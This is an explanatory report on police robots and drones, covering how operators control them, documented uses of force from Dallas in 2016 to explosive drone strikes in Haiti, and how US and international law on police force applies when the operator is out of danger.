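# Police robots: who may command them and what force they may use

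## What police robots are and how people control them

A police robot is a ground or aerial machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the result, at a distance from the officer responsible for it. Police use them to handle suspected bombs, look into rooms that officers prefer not to enter and, increasingly, fly cameras to emergency calls before patrol cars can get there. Few carry weapons. The best-known exception is the bomb-disposal robot that Dallas police loaded with explosives in 2016 to kill a gunman.

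The three-part definition comes from robotics, where people call it "sense-think-act". The legal scholars Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari adopt it in *Regulating Police Robots* because it covers everything from a drone flown with a joystick to a machine that patrols a car park by itself. They admit that the word "robot" is contested, and that some of their colleagues doubt whether the law can define it at all. The definition is so broad that knowing a machine is a robot reveals almost nothing about who decides what it does. To find that out, one has to look at how people control it.

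### The machines in service

Bomb-disposal robots run on wheels or treads and usually have cameras and an arm that can pick things up. Police also send them into buildings and up to barricaded doors. Four-legged robots are newer. The best known is Boston Dynamics' Spot, which can open doors with an optional arm. The New York and Los Angeles police have both adopted it.

Drones reach the scene in two ways. An officer may carry one in a patrol car and fly it there to search for a missing person or support a tactical team. Other drones are kept on rooftops, and someone in a control room sends one across the city when a call comes in.

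Patrol robots move around a fixed area to watch it and show a police presence. The usual example is the K5, a wheeled machine from the company Knightscope. New York's police announced in 2023 that one would patrol the Times Square subway station. Some patrol robots run software that flags events chosen in advance, such as an open window or a person in a restricted area. Vendors also sell robots that swim and robots that an officer can throw into a room.

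### Grades of control

In an invented case, a man with a gun has shut himself in a flat. As far as the police know, he is alone, but nobody can find his neighbour, who may be inside too. Officers wait behind cover. A tracked robot with a camera, a loudspeaker and an arm is at the door.

The simplest way to run that robot is remote control, also called teleoperation, in which a person directs each movement. The operator is whoever steers or supervises the robot at a given moment. To open the door, the operator drives the robot forward, raises the arm, closes the gripper on the handle and turns it. When she lets go of the controls, the robot stops. Bomb-disposal robots mostly work like this.

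With assisted remote control, the operator still steers, but the robot helps with parts of the job. Isaacs and colleagues give the examples of a robot that avoids a collision when its user steers it at an obstacle, and of one that helps to grip an object. At the flat, the operator would point the arm at the handle and the software would close the fingers, but she would still make all the decisions.

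Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task itself while a person watches and can override it. For example, the operator marks the kitchen on a floor plan and the robot finds its own way there, while she watches its video feed and stops it if she dislikes what she sees. A remotely controlled robot does very little without her input, but this one keeps going unless she steps in, so much depends on whether she is looking at the right screen at the right moment.

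With the most autonomous form of control, a person gives the robot a goal, such as searching a flat and reporting anyone it finds, and the robot decides how to carry it out. Isaacs and colleagues call this "executive control". It does not exist for sieges, but owners can already set some patrol robots to make routine rounds without human supervision.

These grades of control apply to tasks more than to machines. An operator may steer a robot by hand up a staircase, let it cross a hall under supervision, and take over again at the door. So the grade of control over a robot's movement does not determine the grade of control over its use of force. A robot that finds its own way to the kitchen may still need a person to fire any weapon it carries. With autonomous force, the machine selects the target and triggers the weapon itself.

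### Drones that answer emergency calls

Most of the movement along this scale involves drones. In 2018 the police of Chula Vista, California, began launching drones from the roof of their headquarters to answer calls to 911, the US emergency number. This practice is called "drone as first responder", or DFR. The drone flies to the address and streams video to a control room and to the officers on their way.

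People make several decisions before that happens. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide for police from a technology-testing centre that the US Justice Department funds, describes how this works in Brookhaven, a city of about 60,000 in Georgia. A communications operator listens to the 911 call live and considers what sort of call it is, whether the drone will have a line of sight, and whether it would make the responding officers safer. If a drone seems useful, she asks a pilot stationed on a roof to launch one. In 2024 the programme handled over 1,700 calls. The drone arrived first at 72% of them, and its average response time was 70 seconds.

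In some places the software does more. In *Drone Debrief*, an article from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, a retired officer from Campbell, California, describes a rooftop box that opens and a drone that flies a pre-programmed route to the call. Police in Miami Beach still fly most of their missions by hand, according to CJTTEC, because the streets are tight and the pilots work closely with officers on the ground. But they are also testing a system that launches the drone without a pilot operating the controls. When an officer at a traffic stop asks for backup, the officer's body camera broadcasts its position and the drone flies there by itself. CJTTEC also lists launches triggered by a sensor, such as a gunshot detector, without anyone asking for the drone, and expects programmes to move towards dispatch with no human involvement.

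The clearest example of supervised autonomy now in use is one pilot overseeing several drones at once. In September 2025, Skydio, a US drone maker, won federal approval for the Las Vegas police to fly this way. It won approval for a New York power utility in January 2026, and twelve more agencies followed in March, including the New York City and San Francisco police. One pilot may oversee up to four aircraft. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, by Player and Stoltz, describes how the software and the pilot divide the work. (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight", where the pilot cannot see the aircraft.) The software picks a route around buildings and terrain, brings a drone home when its battery runs low or its connection drops, and releases a parachute if the aircraft loses control. The pilot watches all four on one map, can take manual control of any of them with a click, and can order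 the whole group to pause, descend or return.

Player and Stoltz, who work for Skydio, call the pilot's new job "orchestration". They report that the FAA was worried about workload, and how one person could supervise several aircraft without a loss of safety. Their answer is Skydio's own software. It may be a good answer, but outsiders will find it hard to check because nobody published the conditions of each approval with the announcement, as the trade site DroneXL (2026) pointed out. Their answer also addresses air safety, not the harder question of whether a pilot with four video feeds can judge what the people in any one of them are doing.

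Police are moving from human-operated surveillance towards autonomous drones that run on AI, but the shift is less advanced than Lipton (2026) describes in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. So far, the main task software has taken over is flying. The standard federal approval is still based on one pilot for each drone, and in most programmes a person still listens to the calls and decides which ones warrant a drone.

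### How many there are

Nobody seems to know how many of these programmes are running; people quote the number of waivers instead. US flight rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, which a pilot at a desk cannot do, so a police department needs a waiver from the FAA before it can send a drone out of sight. In April 2025 the FAA cut the wait for a waiver from months to about a week. EFF found from a public-records release that over 1,000 police, fire and other public safety agencies had a waiver under the new process by February 2026. Skydio put the number above 1,100 in March.

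Many waiver holders have not yet launched anything. The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, calls DFR "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations" and describes it as usually a semi-autonomous flight out of the pilot's sight, for a purpose that each department defines. CJTTEC, writing after the April 2025 change, estimated that 1,700 US agencies used drones in some way but only several dozen ran a DFR programme, and added that the exact number was unknown. The number of DFR programmes in late 2026 is probably well above several dozen and well below a thousand.

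The older waiver counts are even less reliable. An FAA representative told EFF that the agency had granted 976 DFR waivers between 2018 and April 2025. Police1, a news site for officers, put the approvals from 2018 to 2024 at just over 50. The two sources are probably counting different things. Skydio's staff mention more than 600 approvals of an earlier type, which let police fly drones beyond the pilot's sight in emergencies, and the larger total may well include them. Approvals have jumped recently by either count.

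Flight numbers give a better sense of use. Las Vegas police, with 13 rooftop stations, logged over 10,000 flights in 2025, more than any other US police force, according to DroneXL. Chula Vista police have flown more than 25,000 since their program began. Axon, which makes the Taser and sells drone systems, told shareholders in early 2026 that a DFR mission starts somewhere in the United States about every 30 seconds, an estimate DroneXL (2026) repeated in August. That would be about a million flights a year, equal to a hundred departments each flying as much as Las Vegas did in 2025. Either use grew very fast in a few months or Axon's estimate is too high.

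Even so, new drone programmes keep opening. Sterling Heights, Michigan, now has three docking stations and can launch a drone in as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported that Part 108, a general federal rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, was still under review on 3 December 2026.

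These drones are mainly flying cameras. Other equipment CJTTEC lists for them includes loudspeakers, lights, defibrillators and Narcan (a drug that reverses opioid overdoses), none of which are weapons. The drones are relevant to the use of force because they are making it normal for police to act through a machine while the person in charge of it is somewhere else.

### Two questions at the door

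Suppose the robot at the flat also carries pepper spray. It is now an armed robot, meaning one that carries something designed to injure, incapacitate or kill a person. Pepper spray, Tasers and impact rounds are less-lethal weapons, which are designed to incapacitate with a lower risk of death. Some risk remains, because spray in a closed room also reaches a neighbour, who may have a lung condition nobody knows about. Lethal force is force likely to kill or cause serious injury, such as a gunshot or an explosive charge.

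Several people now have some claim to direct the robot. The operator works the controls and sees the hallway through a single camera. The incident commander runs the whole police response at the scene and decides where officers stand, whether to keep talking and when to go in. The commander has heard about the missing neighbour but may not have seen the video. An officer crouching by the stairs has the best view of the door and may be shouting for somebody to use the spray.

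Command authority is the recognised right to tell the robot what to do. Force approval is a named person's decision that a particular use of force may go ahead. An operator may have command authority without the right to approve force. For example, they may be entitled to drive the robot into a hall, turn its camera and open a door, but not to decide that it should spray a man inside.

The people at the scene must work within limits set by others. The law on police force comes first, and it limits what any officer may do, with or without a robot. Within that law, an elected body such as a city council can decide whether the department may have a robot and for what purposes. Weapon rules then determine what the robot may carry. The incident commander chooses a plan within these limits, and the operator carries it out. A commander cannot approve a weapon that the council has forbidden. If the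 commander's order is unlawful, it remains unlawful however carefully the operator follows it.

A police robot has no authority of its own, but its designers can build in some of the limits on its use. Skydio's routing software already plans each flight within altitude limits. A manufacturer could in principle build similar limits into a weapon's controls, so that the robot at the door would not release its spray until the right person had approved it.

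## Force that police robots have used so far

US police are publicly known to have killed one person with a robot, in Dallas in July 2016. They used a bomb-disposal robot that was neither built nor bought as a weapon. Other police forces have used robots to take a gun from a suspect, to spread tear gas and, in Haiti, to kill well over a thousand people.

### Dallas, July 2016

On the evening of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist who had served in Afghanistan, opened fire on police officers at a Black Lives Matter protest in downtown Dallas. He said he wanted to kill white people after police in Louisiana and Minnesota had shot two Black men dead. He killed five officers and wounded nine others and two civilians, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016).

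Johnson then holed up on the second floor of El Centro, a community college. WTVR's *How police used robot, explosives to take out Dallas sniper* (2016) reports that police fought him for about 45 minutes and negotiated with him for about two hours. The talks were by telephone. Johnson sang, laughed and taunted the negotiators, according to The Gazette, and eventually the shooting started again.

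The police chief, David Brown, told the commanders of his tactical team to come up with a plan that would not put another officer in the line of fire. When he returned from briefing reporters 15 or 20 minutes later, they proposed attaching explosives to the bomb squad's robot and driving it up to Johnson. Brown approved the plan. Two officers operated the robot, and early on 8 July its charge killed Johnson.

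The robot that Dallas police used to kill a suspect in 2016 was a Remotec Andros, a tracked machine with an extending arm. The police had bought it in 2008 for $151,000, according to CNN (2016), and it carried about a pound of the plastic explosive C-4. The blast slightly damaged the arm, but the robot still worked. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* found nothing in the department's 12 pages of training papers to suggest that anyone had thought of arming it before. MuckRock also reports that the robot came from the 1033 program, which passes surplus military equipment to police; this conflicts with CNN's account of a purchase. Experts interviewed for The Texas Tribune's *Police Use of Robot to Kill Dallas Suspect Unprecedented, Experts Say* (2016) said US police had never before killed someone with a robot.

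The approval to use force in Dallas is unusually easy to trace. The tactical commanders proposed the plan, and the department's most senior officer approved it, knowing who the target was and what the weapon would do.

It is less clear what other options Brown had. The alternative he discussed in interviews was a sniper. Johnson was behind a brick wall, and Brown told reporters that nobody could get a shot at him without stepping into view, according to Government Technology. Brown called the approach a "fatal funnel". He was also sure that Johnson meant to keep killing. "This wasn't an ethical dilemma for me," Brown said, according to ABC7's *Dallas PD chief defends decision to kill suspect in deadly ambush*. Time reported that he told CNN he had no patience for critics who had been somewhere safe.

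Brown's argument against using a sniper is hard to dispute, given what Johnson had already done to officers who came within range. But it concerns only how to kill Johnson safely, not whether the police had to kill him that night or could have kept him surrounded and kept talking. That depends largely on what he said on the telephone, which outsiders have not been able to check. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reports that the authorities were still withholding the negotiation transcripts and ballistic reports when the case ended.

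The case ended on 31 January 2018, when prosecutors announced that a grand jury had declined to charge the officers. A grand jury has to examine every police shooting, as the district attorney pointed out in CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*, so the hearing was not a response to the robot. The grand jury decided only whether to prosecute anyone, and it did so in private, so nobody had to explain in public whether a robot with a bomb was an acceptable police tactic. No US force is known to have killed anyone that way since, although San Francisco's city government briefly authorized its police to do so in 2022.

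### Disarming, gassing and pinning suspects

Two months after Dallas, sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot to end a standoff without hurting anyone. On 8 September 2016 they chased a man suspected of attempted murder into a dark field in Lancaster. A helicopter crew found him lying in a hollow behind a bank of earth, surrounded by shrubs and fencing wire. He had a gun and refused to surrender for more than six hours.

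The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Lancaster Gunman Disarmed by LASD Special Weapons Team Robot* (2016) describes how its tactical team used a robot to disarm the man. Officers in armoured vehicles pulled up in front of him and called to him over loudspeakers. While he watched them, the team steered the robot up behind him. Its camera showed him on his stomach with the gun by his feet. The robot picked up the gun, took it back to the officers, then returned and pulled the wire away. The man looked up, saw that the gun was gone, and surrendered.

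This account comes from a press release inviting journalists to see the robot, so it is unlikely to emphasize anything that went badly. It credits the plan to the team and does not name an officer who approved it. The outcome is easy to verify, though, because the man survived to face charges. The sheriff's department called it one of very few known cases of its kind and conceded that the method would not always work. It worked here because the man had put his gun down within the robot's reach and was looking the other way, whereas Johnson, in Dallas, was still shooting.

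The clearest recent American case of a robot using force directly on a person happened in Lubbock, Texas, in September 2024. A man wanted on a warrant had barricaded himself in a motel room and fired at the police who came for him, then at the negotiators. A police sniper shot him, according to JOE's *The moment police robot tear gasses man and runs him over* (2024). He survived and stayed in the room, and the regional bomb squad sent its robot to the window.

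The man threw what looked like a sheet over the robot to stop it from firing tear gas into the room. The operator shook the sheet off and released the gas. Several minutes later the man crawled out through the broken window, and the operator drove the robot on top of him, as Counter-IED Report's *Texas* describes. Officers then arrested him, nearly two hours after the standoff began.

The robot was carrying the tear gas to use as a less-lethal weapon, but the operator also used the robot's own weight as force by driving it onto the man. A rule that only listed the weapons a robot may carry would not cover this. It is not publicly clear who approved either use of force, or whether the operator decided on the spot to pin the man. There seems to have been no public inquiry into the robot's part in the arrest.

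Some cases are described too vaguely to classify. In Levelland, Texas, a gunman killed one officer and wounded four in 2021. Police sent robots into the house and then used gas, which drove him out, according to FOX 4's *Gunman captured in standoff that killed 1 officer, wounded 4*. The robots may have carried the gas, or they may only have been used to locate him.

### Tear-gas drones and Chinese patrol robots

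Police in India and Israel have dropped tear gas from drones onto crowds. In February 2024, when farmers from Punjab tried to march on Delhi, police in the neighbouring state of Haryana dropped tear gas shells on them from drones at the Shambhu border crossing. Some farmers flew kites to try to bring the drones down. Officials in Punjab complained that the drones had crossed into their state, where Haryana's police had no authority to use force.

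In 2018 Israel's Border Police, a branch of the national police, used drones to drop gas on Palestinians protesting at the Gaza fence. In April 2022 Israeli police also used a drone to drop gas at the al-Aqsa mosque compound in Jerusalem.

The gas in Lubbock was meant for one man in one room, but gas dropped from a drone reaches everyone underneath, including people who are trying to leave. It is hard to say how much harm the drones did, because police on the ground in Haryana and at the Gaza fence were firing gas at the same crowds. It is unclear which officers approved the drops, and there seems to have been no inquiry specifically into the drones.

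Chinese patrol robots get a lot of attention in this debate, but there seems to be no confirmed case of either AnBot or the RT-G using a weapon on a member of the public. AnBot, which Chinese developers showed in 2016, came with an electric-shock device. The newer RT-G, made by Logon Technology, is a large rolling ball that has patrolled with police in the city of Wenzhou. Its maker advertises it with a net launcher and tear gas. Videos of the RT-G on a shopping street are good evidence that Chinese police have taken it on patrol, but not that it has ever caught anyone in a net.

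### Explosive drones in Haiti

On 1 March 2025, a Haitian task force of police units and foreign contractors, set up by Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, began attacking gangs with explosive drones. A coalition of gangs was then advancing through the capital, Port-au-Prince, and many people feared the whole city would fall. Gangs control areas where about one in four Haitians live, according to UN findings reported in *Gangs tighten grip on Haiti despite more aggressive policing, UN report finds* (Pelaez-Fernandez and Morland, 2026).

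The contractors work for Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, the founder of the security firm Blackwater. Nearly 200 of them are in Haiti, according to Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026). The drones are small quadcopters with explosives attached. The pilot wears a closed headset that shows the drone's camera feed until the explosion.

The pilots seem to be mostly contractors. Diego Da Rin, who follows Haiti for the International Crisis Group, says in the Inter-American Dialogue's *What’s Behind the Use of Drones in Haiti’s Conflict?* that company staff are in charge of operating the drones. The task force operates outside the normal oversight of the national police, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. The Haitian politician Fritz Jean would tell reporters only that the prime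 minister directs the programme, HaitiLibre reported. His statement does not reveal who approves a particular strike, or whether anyone other than the pilot does.

Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed and 738 injured in 141 drone operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026) reprints the figures. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who were reportedly not gang members. The UN human rights office also counted 60 dead bystanders, 13 of them children, but its count included helicopter attacks and ended six days earlier.

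The best-known drone strike is also the one that sources disagree about most. On 20 September 2025 a drone exploded in Simon Pelé, a gang-held part of Haiti's capital, where a gang was handing out presents to children. Human Rights Watch found that it killed ten people who did not belong to any gang, nine of them children aged 3 to 12, according to Peoples Dispatch's *Over 1200 killed in drone strikes in Haiti* (2026). The UN human rights office says four children were killed while playing in the street near a party that gang members were attending. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, reports 15 civilians dead, eight of them children, and dates the strike to 23 September, in an account reprinted by Small Wars Journal. In all three accounts, the attack killed at least four children.

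The UN's figures for early 2026 allow a comparison that the UN itself does not make. BINUH's *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026), from the UN's office in the country, covers January to March. It gives totals for all operations against gangs and for ground operations alone, so the drone figures can be worked out by subtraction:

| January to March 2026 | Killed | Injured | Bystanders among the killed and injured |
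|---|---|---|---|
| Ground operations | 626 | 304 | 319 (34%) |
| Drone operations | 523 | 150 | 69 (10%) |

On these numbers, bystanders made up a smaller share of the drones' victims than of the victims of police and soldiers on foot. This is some evidence that drones are more precise, but it is weaker than it looks. Drone strikes also killed a much larger share of the people they hit, and the percentages depend on someone deciding afterwards which of the dead belonged to a gang. That can be hard to judge in a neighbourhood a gang runs, and harder still when between 30% and 50% of gang members are children, according to a UNICEF estimate that Paton Walsh and Hu cite in *Inside Erik Prince’s secretive operation taking on Haiti’s gangs* (2026).

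Of the 69 bystanders, 41 died. The 69 also include two girls, aged seven and nine, who were badly injured when a drone fell into the yard of their home on 11 March. One of them lost a foot. Small Wars Journal wrongly reports the figure as 69 people killed in a single attack on a gang leader's house.

Recorded harm to bystanders has fallen since. BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) records nine killed or injured by drones from April to June, six of them children. From July to September, drones killed at least four people, including two children, and injured ten, according to Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026). Il Post attributes the recent slowdown in strikes to gangs leaving the central districts that the task force had attacked most.

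Together these counts suggest that the drones have killed roughly a hundred bystanders. The true figure could be much higher. The UN and Human Rights Watch both present their figures as minimums. Gang members and relatives of the dead told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians, though gang members have a reason to exaggerate.

Il Post's estimate that each drone killed almost nine people, compared with about one in Ukraine, is less convincing because it divides deaths by operations, and an operation can involve several drones. Paton Walsh and Hu, reporting for CNN, put the total at over 2,000 strikes by October 2026. One drone per operation would have produced far fewer, even if the faster pace of November 2025 to January 2026 had continued.

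The drones have also killed people on the government's side. An explosive drone went off by accident at a police base in August 2025 and killed two officers, according to Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes including 60 civilians* (2026). A similar accident killed three soldiers from El Salvador, whose troops arrived in late October 2026 with their own explosive drones.

BINUH wrote in its report on early 2026 that it knew of no inquiry into deaths and injuries from these operations, even where children were among the victims. The UN human rights office's spokesperson said that some or even most of the strikes could be described as targeted killings, because the task force picked out particular people in advance and set out to kill them (UNOG Newsroom, *Haiti UN Human Rights report*).

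Prince does not really dispute the aim. He told CNN that wars are won by removing large numbers of enemy fighters, and said of the gang members that "the best place for them is in the ground." A soldier might talk this way about an enemy army, but police are supposed to arrest people where they can. Some legal experts also doubt that Haiti's gangs are organised enough for the fighting to count as a war. BINUH holds the task force to the standards for police, which it says also bind anyone else who uses lethal force for the state.

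### How rare this is, and who was steering

During the period Human Rights Watch studied, the task force's drones killed almost four people a day, while US police have killed one person with a robot in more than ten years. The US figure is probably right, because a killing by a police robot would be very hard to keep out of the news. How often US police have used robots for lesser force is much less certain. The cases above came to light through press releases and striking video, and if nobody films a robot putting gas through a window, the only record may be a police report.

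People steered the machines in Dallas, Lancaster and Lubbock, and pilots in headsets fly the drones in Haiti. There is less documentation of how much the tear-gas drones did autonomously, but there is no confirmed case of a police robot selecting a person and using a weapon on its own. Dallas is the only one of these cases in which the public knows the name of the person who approved the force.

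## The legal test for force when no officer is in danger

Judges and lawmakers wrote most of the rules on police force with an officer in mind who is standing within reach of the suspect. The rules still bind an officer who steers a robot from behind a wall, because she is using force on someone even if a machine delivers it. But she loses some of the usual justifications, since she can rarely claim that she used the robot's weapon to save her own life.

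### The test in US courts

The main limit on police force in the United States is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which bans unreasonable seizures. Shooting a suspect counts as seizing him. The modern rule on when police may shoot comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985).

One night in October 1974, a Memphis police officer named Elton Hymon found a burglary suspect, Edward Garner, crouching by a fence behind a house. Hymon could see Garner's face and hands and was fairly sure he had no gun. When Garner began to climb the fence, Hymon thought he would get away and shot him in the back of the head, killing him. Tennessee law allowed the shooting because it let officers use "all the necessary means" to arrest someone who fled.

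In Tennessee v. Garner (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not allow police to use deadly force against every fleeing felony suspect. "It is not better that all felony suspects die than that they escape," the majority wrote. Police may use deadly force to stop an escape only if it is necessary and they have probable cause (good factual grounds) to believe the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. They must also give a warning if feasible.

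Tennessee had argued that its rule was centuries old. One of the Court's reasons for dropping it bears directly on robots. The rule came from a time when weapons were crude and an officer could rarely kill a suspect except in a hand-to-hand struggle, which put his own life at risk. Police did not carry handguns until the later nineteenth century. Once they could kill from a distance, the same rule had much harsher consequences. The decision is therefore a precedent for rethinking a rule on police force because technology has moved the officer out of danger.

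The Court also looked at police departments' own rules. Only 7.5% of departmental and municipal policies explicitly allowed deadly force against any felon, which suggested that police could do their work without that power. Departments that write strict rules for robots could influence later judgments in the same way, although those rules would not bind a court.

In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court set out the general test for force during a stop or arrest, from a shove to a gunshot. The test, called objective reasonableness, is what a reasonable officer would have done in the circumstances. The three facts that matter most, as quoted in Police Magazine, are how serious the suspected crime is, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he is resisting arrest or trying to flee. A court must judge from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on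 the scene, without hindsight, and allow for the fact that police often make split-second judgments in tense, fast-changing situations.

Many criminologists think that allowance is partly responsible for the high number of people American police kill, according to the ABA Journal's *Doctrine protecting officers for split-second decisions is blamed for more police killings*.

Some courts went further and looked only at the instant of the shooting. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). In April 2016, Officer Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes started to drive away, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill and two seconds later fired inside without being able to see into the car, killing Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for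 his life, and ruled in his favour.

The justices unanimously sent the case back, holding that a court must consider everything relevant that led up to the shooting, including any warnings the officer gave. Those earlier events can help either side. As an example, the justices cited a 2014 decision in favour of an officer who had fired into a car that was almost at a standstill. The driver had just led police on a five-minute chase, at times over 100 miles an hour, and was still trying to get away.

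In Barnes v. Felix, the Supreme Court did not decide whether it counts against an officer that he created the danger himself, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the car. The same question could easily come up at a siege if police send a robot to a man's door and he starts shooting.

### Stricter rules

The Constitution sets a minimum, and states can demand more. California's *Assembly Bill No. 392* (2019) amended section 835a of the state's Penal Code so that an officer may use deadly force only when she reasonably believes it is necessary for one of two purposes. The first is to defend someone against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The second is to catch a person fleeing after a felony that involved such harm, if the officer reasonably believes the person will kill or seriously injure someone unless caught immediately. Officers must use other resources and techniques if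 a reasonable officer would find them safe and feasible.

The most important word in the California law is "imminent", which means that the person must have the ability, opportunity and apparent intent to cause death or serious injury immediately. A fear of future harm is not enough, however likely the harm is. Police also may not use deadly force on someone who endangers only himself, which matters in sieges because some people who barricade themselves are suicidal. An officer does not have to abandon an arrest because the person resists. But the law distinguishes retreat from "tactical repositioning", and backing a robot away from a door seems to be repositioning.

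The legislature amended *California Penal Code § 835a* again, effective January 2026. The section still opens by declaring that police should use deadly force only when necessary to defend human life.

The best-known international standard is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which is guidance for governments rather than a treaty. Under principle 9, police may fire at people only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest someone who presents that danger and resists or tries to escape. Even then, they may fire only if less extreme means are insufficient, and may kill intentionally only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". An American court may accept a killing as reasonable even though a more patient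 officer could have avoided it, but it is hard to see how principle 9 could allow that killing.

Other parts of the same document suit robots surprisingly well for its age. Governments should give police shields, helmets and bulletproof vehicles so that officers have less need for weapons of any kind. A robot that goes to the door in an officer's place protects the officer as a shield would. Police must try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and must get medical help to anyone they injure as early as they can. A robot with pepper spray can do little to help the person it has sprayed, so someone has to be ready to go in after it. Governments also may not cite political instability or an emergency to justify departing from the principles, which rules out the most obvious defence of Haiti's drone strikes.

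Principle 9, read literally, covers firearms but not a bomb strapped to a robot. General Comment 36, in which the United Nations Human Rights Committee interprets the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, is broader. It accepts that lethal force in self-defence can be lawful under certain conditions, but governments should establish any such exception in law and back it with effective safeguards against arbitrary killing. A police force that improvises a new way to kill someone during a siege, without a rule covering it, will find it hard to show that it had those safeguards.

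National laws often fall short of these standards. The United Nations' *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014) called for a concerted effort to bring domestic rules on police killings into line with them. It also asked the Human Rights Council to set out a legal framework for armed drones and to keep working on autonomous weapons.

### When the officer is behind a screen

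Under all these rules, only danger to a person justifies lethal force. A robot is property, so if it is the only thing a suspect can hit, nobody can claim to have killed him in self-defence.

Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, apply American self-defence law to robots in public places. They find that someone who reasonably believes a robot is about to injure them may be justified in destroying it, even if they are mistaken and even if the threat was fairly small, but that the robot has no matching right to hurt a person to save itself. Their article is mainly about machines such as delivery robots, and a gunman who knows that the police sent the robot would have a much weaker claim to self-defence. Even if that claim fails, police may arrest him for damaging the robot, but the damage alone does not entitle them to kill him.

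Isaacs and colleagues make the same point about police. They write that an officer may be justified in using force on someone who fires at other officers, but that this "hardly justifies" force against someone who fires at a robot. They are right about lethal force, but the claim is a little too strong for force in general. A man who shoots at a police robot is armed and resisting arrest. Under *Graham*, his resistance weighs in favor of force, and what he did before the police came may too. A court could well accept that police were entitled to use some force to arrest him.

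The law on defence of others still applies when the operator is sitting safely in a van. If a hostage, a neighbour behind a thin wall or an officer on the stairs is in immediate danger, she may have the same grounds for lethal force as an officer in the room. The practical difference is that the police have to identify who was in danger and from what, because the operator can't say "I feared for my life", which would often have been enough from an officer in the doorway.

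It is also less obvious whose knowledge counts. In *Barnes* the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that courts should consider the facts known to the officer at the time, and California's definition is similar. At a robot siege those facts may be spread over several people. The operator might see that the man has put his gun down, while the commander, who has not seen the video, knows that a neighbour is missing. It would be strange if police could defend a killing on the ground that the commander who approved it did not know what the operator could see. The sensible rule is to judge officers who have time to share what they know as if they had done so, but it is not clear that courts would adopt it.

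Fear and haste are also weaker excuses for an operator behind cover, who can usually stop the robot, consult a colleague and look again. Sometimes she can't, such as when a man suddenly turns his gun on a hostage. A court should then make the same allowance for her split-second decision as for any other officer's, but not merely because police work is often rushed. If police keep the robot's video, it can also show the court roughly what she saw and how long she had.

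### Rules that limit police and rules that empower them

Isaacs and colleagues use these points in a general argument about which existing rules should apply to robots. They divide policing rules into those that constrain officers and those that empower them.

Rules that constrain police exist because some police practices harm people. For example, officers need a warrant to search a home, and must read suspects their rights on arrest so that nobody pressures them into confessing. A search does the same harm whether an officer or a machine conducts it, so these rules should generally apply to machines too.

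Empowering rules give police latitude, often because the job is dangerous. For example, an officer who stops someone on reasonable suspicion can pat down his outer clothing if she fears he is armed. The rule protects her from being stabbed or shot. If a robot makes the stop while she is three streets away, she isn't in that danger, so there is little reason to let the robot pat him down. Isaacs and colleagues use the term "human analogue trap" for treating a robot as if it were an officer without checking whether the reasons for the rule still hold.

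Isaacs and colleagues suggest that lawmakers ask whether they want robots to do the task at all, whether there is a reason to give robots the latitude that officers have, and whether the harm that an existing rule prevents would also arise with a robot. The answers can be mixed. For example, after an arrest in a home, police may quickly sweep the rooms for anyone dangerous. The sweep protects officers, which matters less if a robot does it, but it can also protect other people in the house. They suggest that police should perhaps use a robot for such a sweep only when they have reason to believe someone else is there.

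This is hard to apply to force because *Graham* constrains police through its three factors but also empowers them through its allowance for split-second decisions. On one reading, no new law is needed. A court that really considers all the circumstances, as *Barnes* requires, will notice that an operator had forty minutes and was in no danger, and will give her less benefit of the doubt.

That may be too optimistic. Judges have spent decades deferring to officers who were frightened and rushed, and they could go on deferring to robot operators who are neither. Isaacs and colleagues want legislators to set standards for robots "far more stringent" than those for human officers. They would impose strong duties to de-escalate, since the operator is safe, and they suggest allowing robotic force only where it replaces lethal force with something less lethal. They also see a strong case for never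 arming police robots.

Their argument is persuasive where the law gives officers latitude because they are in danger, but weaker where the danger is to somebody else. Much of the law on lethal force protects officers and the public in the same sentence.

### What waiting costs

But a man behind a locked door can still kill people, and waiting may make things worse for those he threatens. A hostage may be bleeding, neighbours may be trapped in their flats, and officers remain within range of his windows while they wait. He can also use the time to reload or move to a room with a better view of the street.

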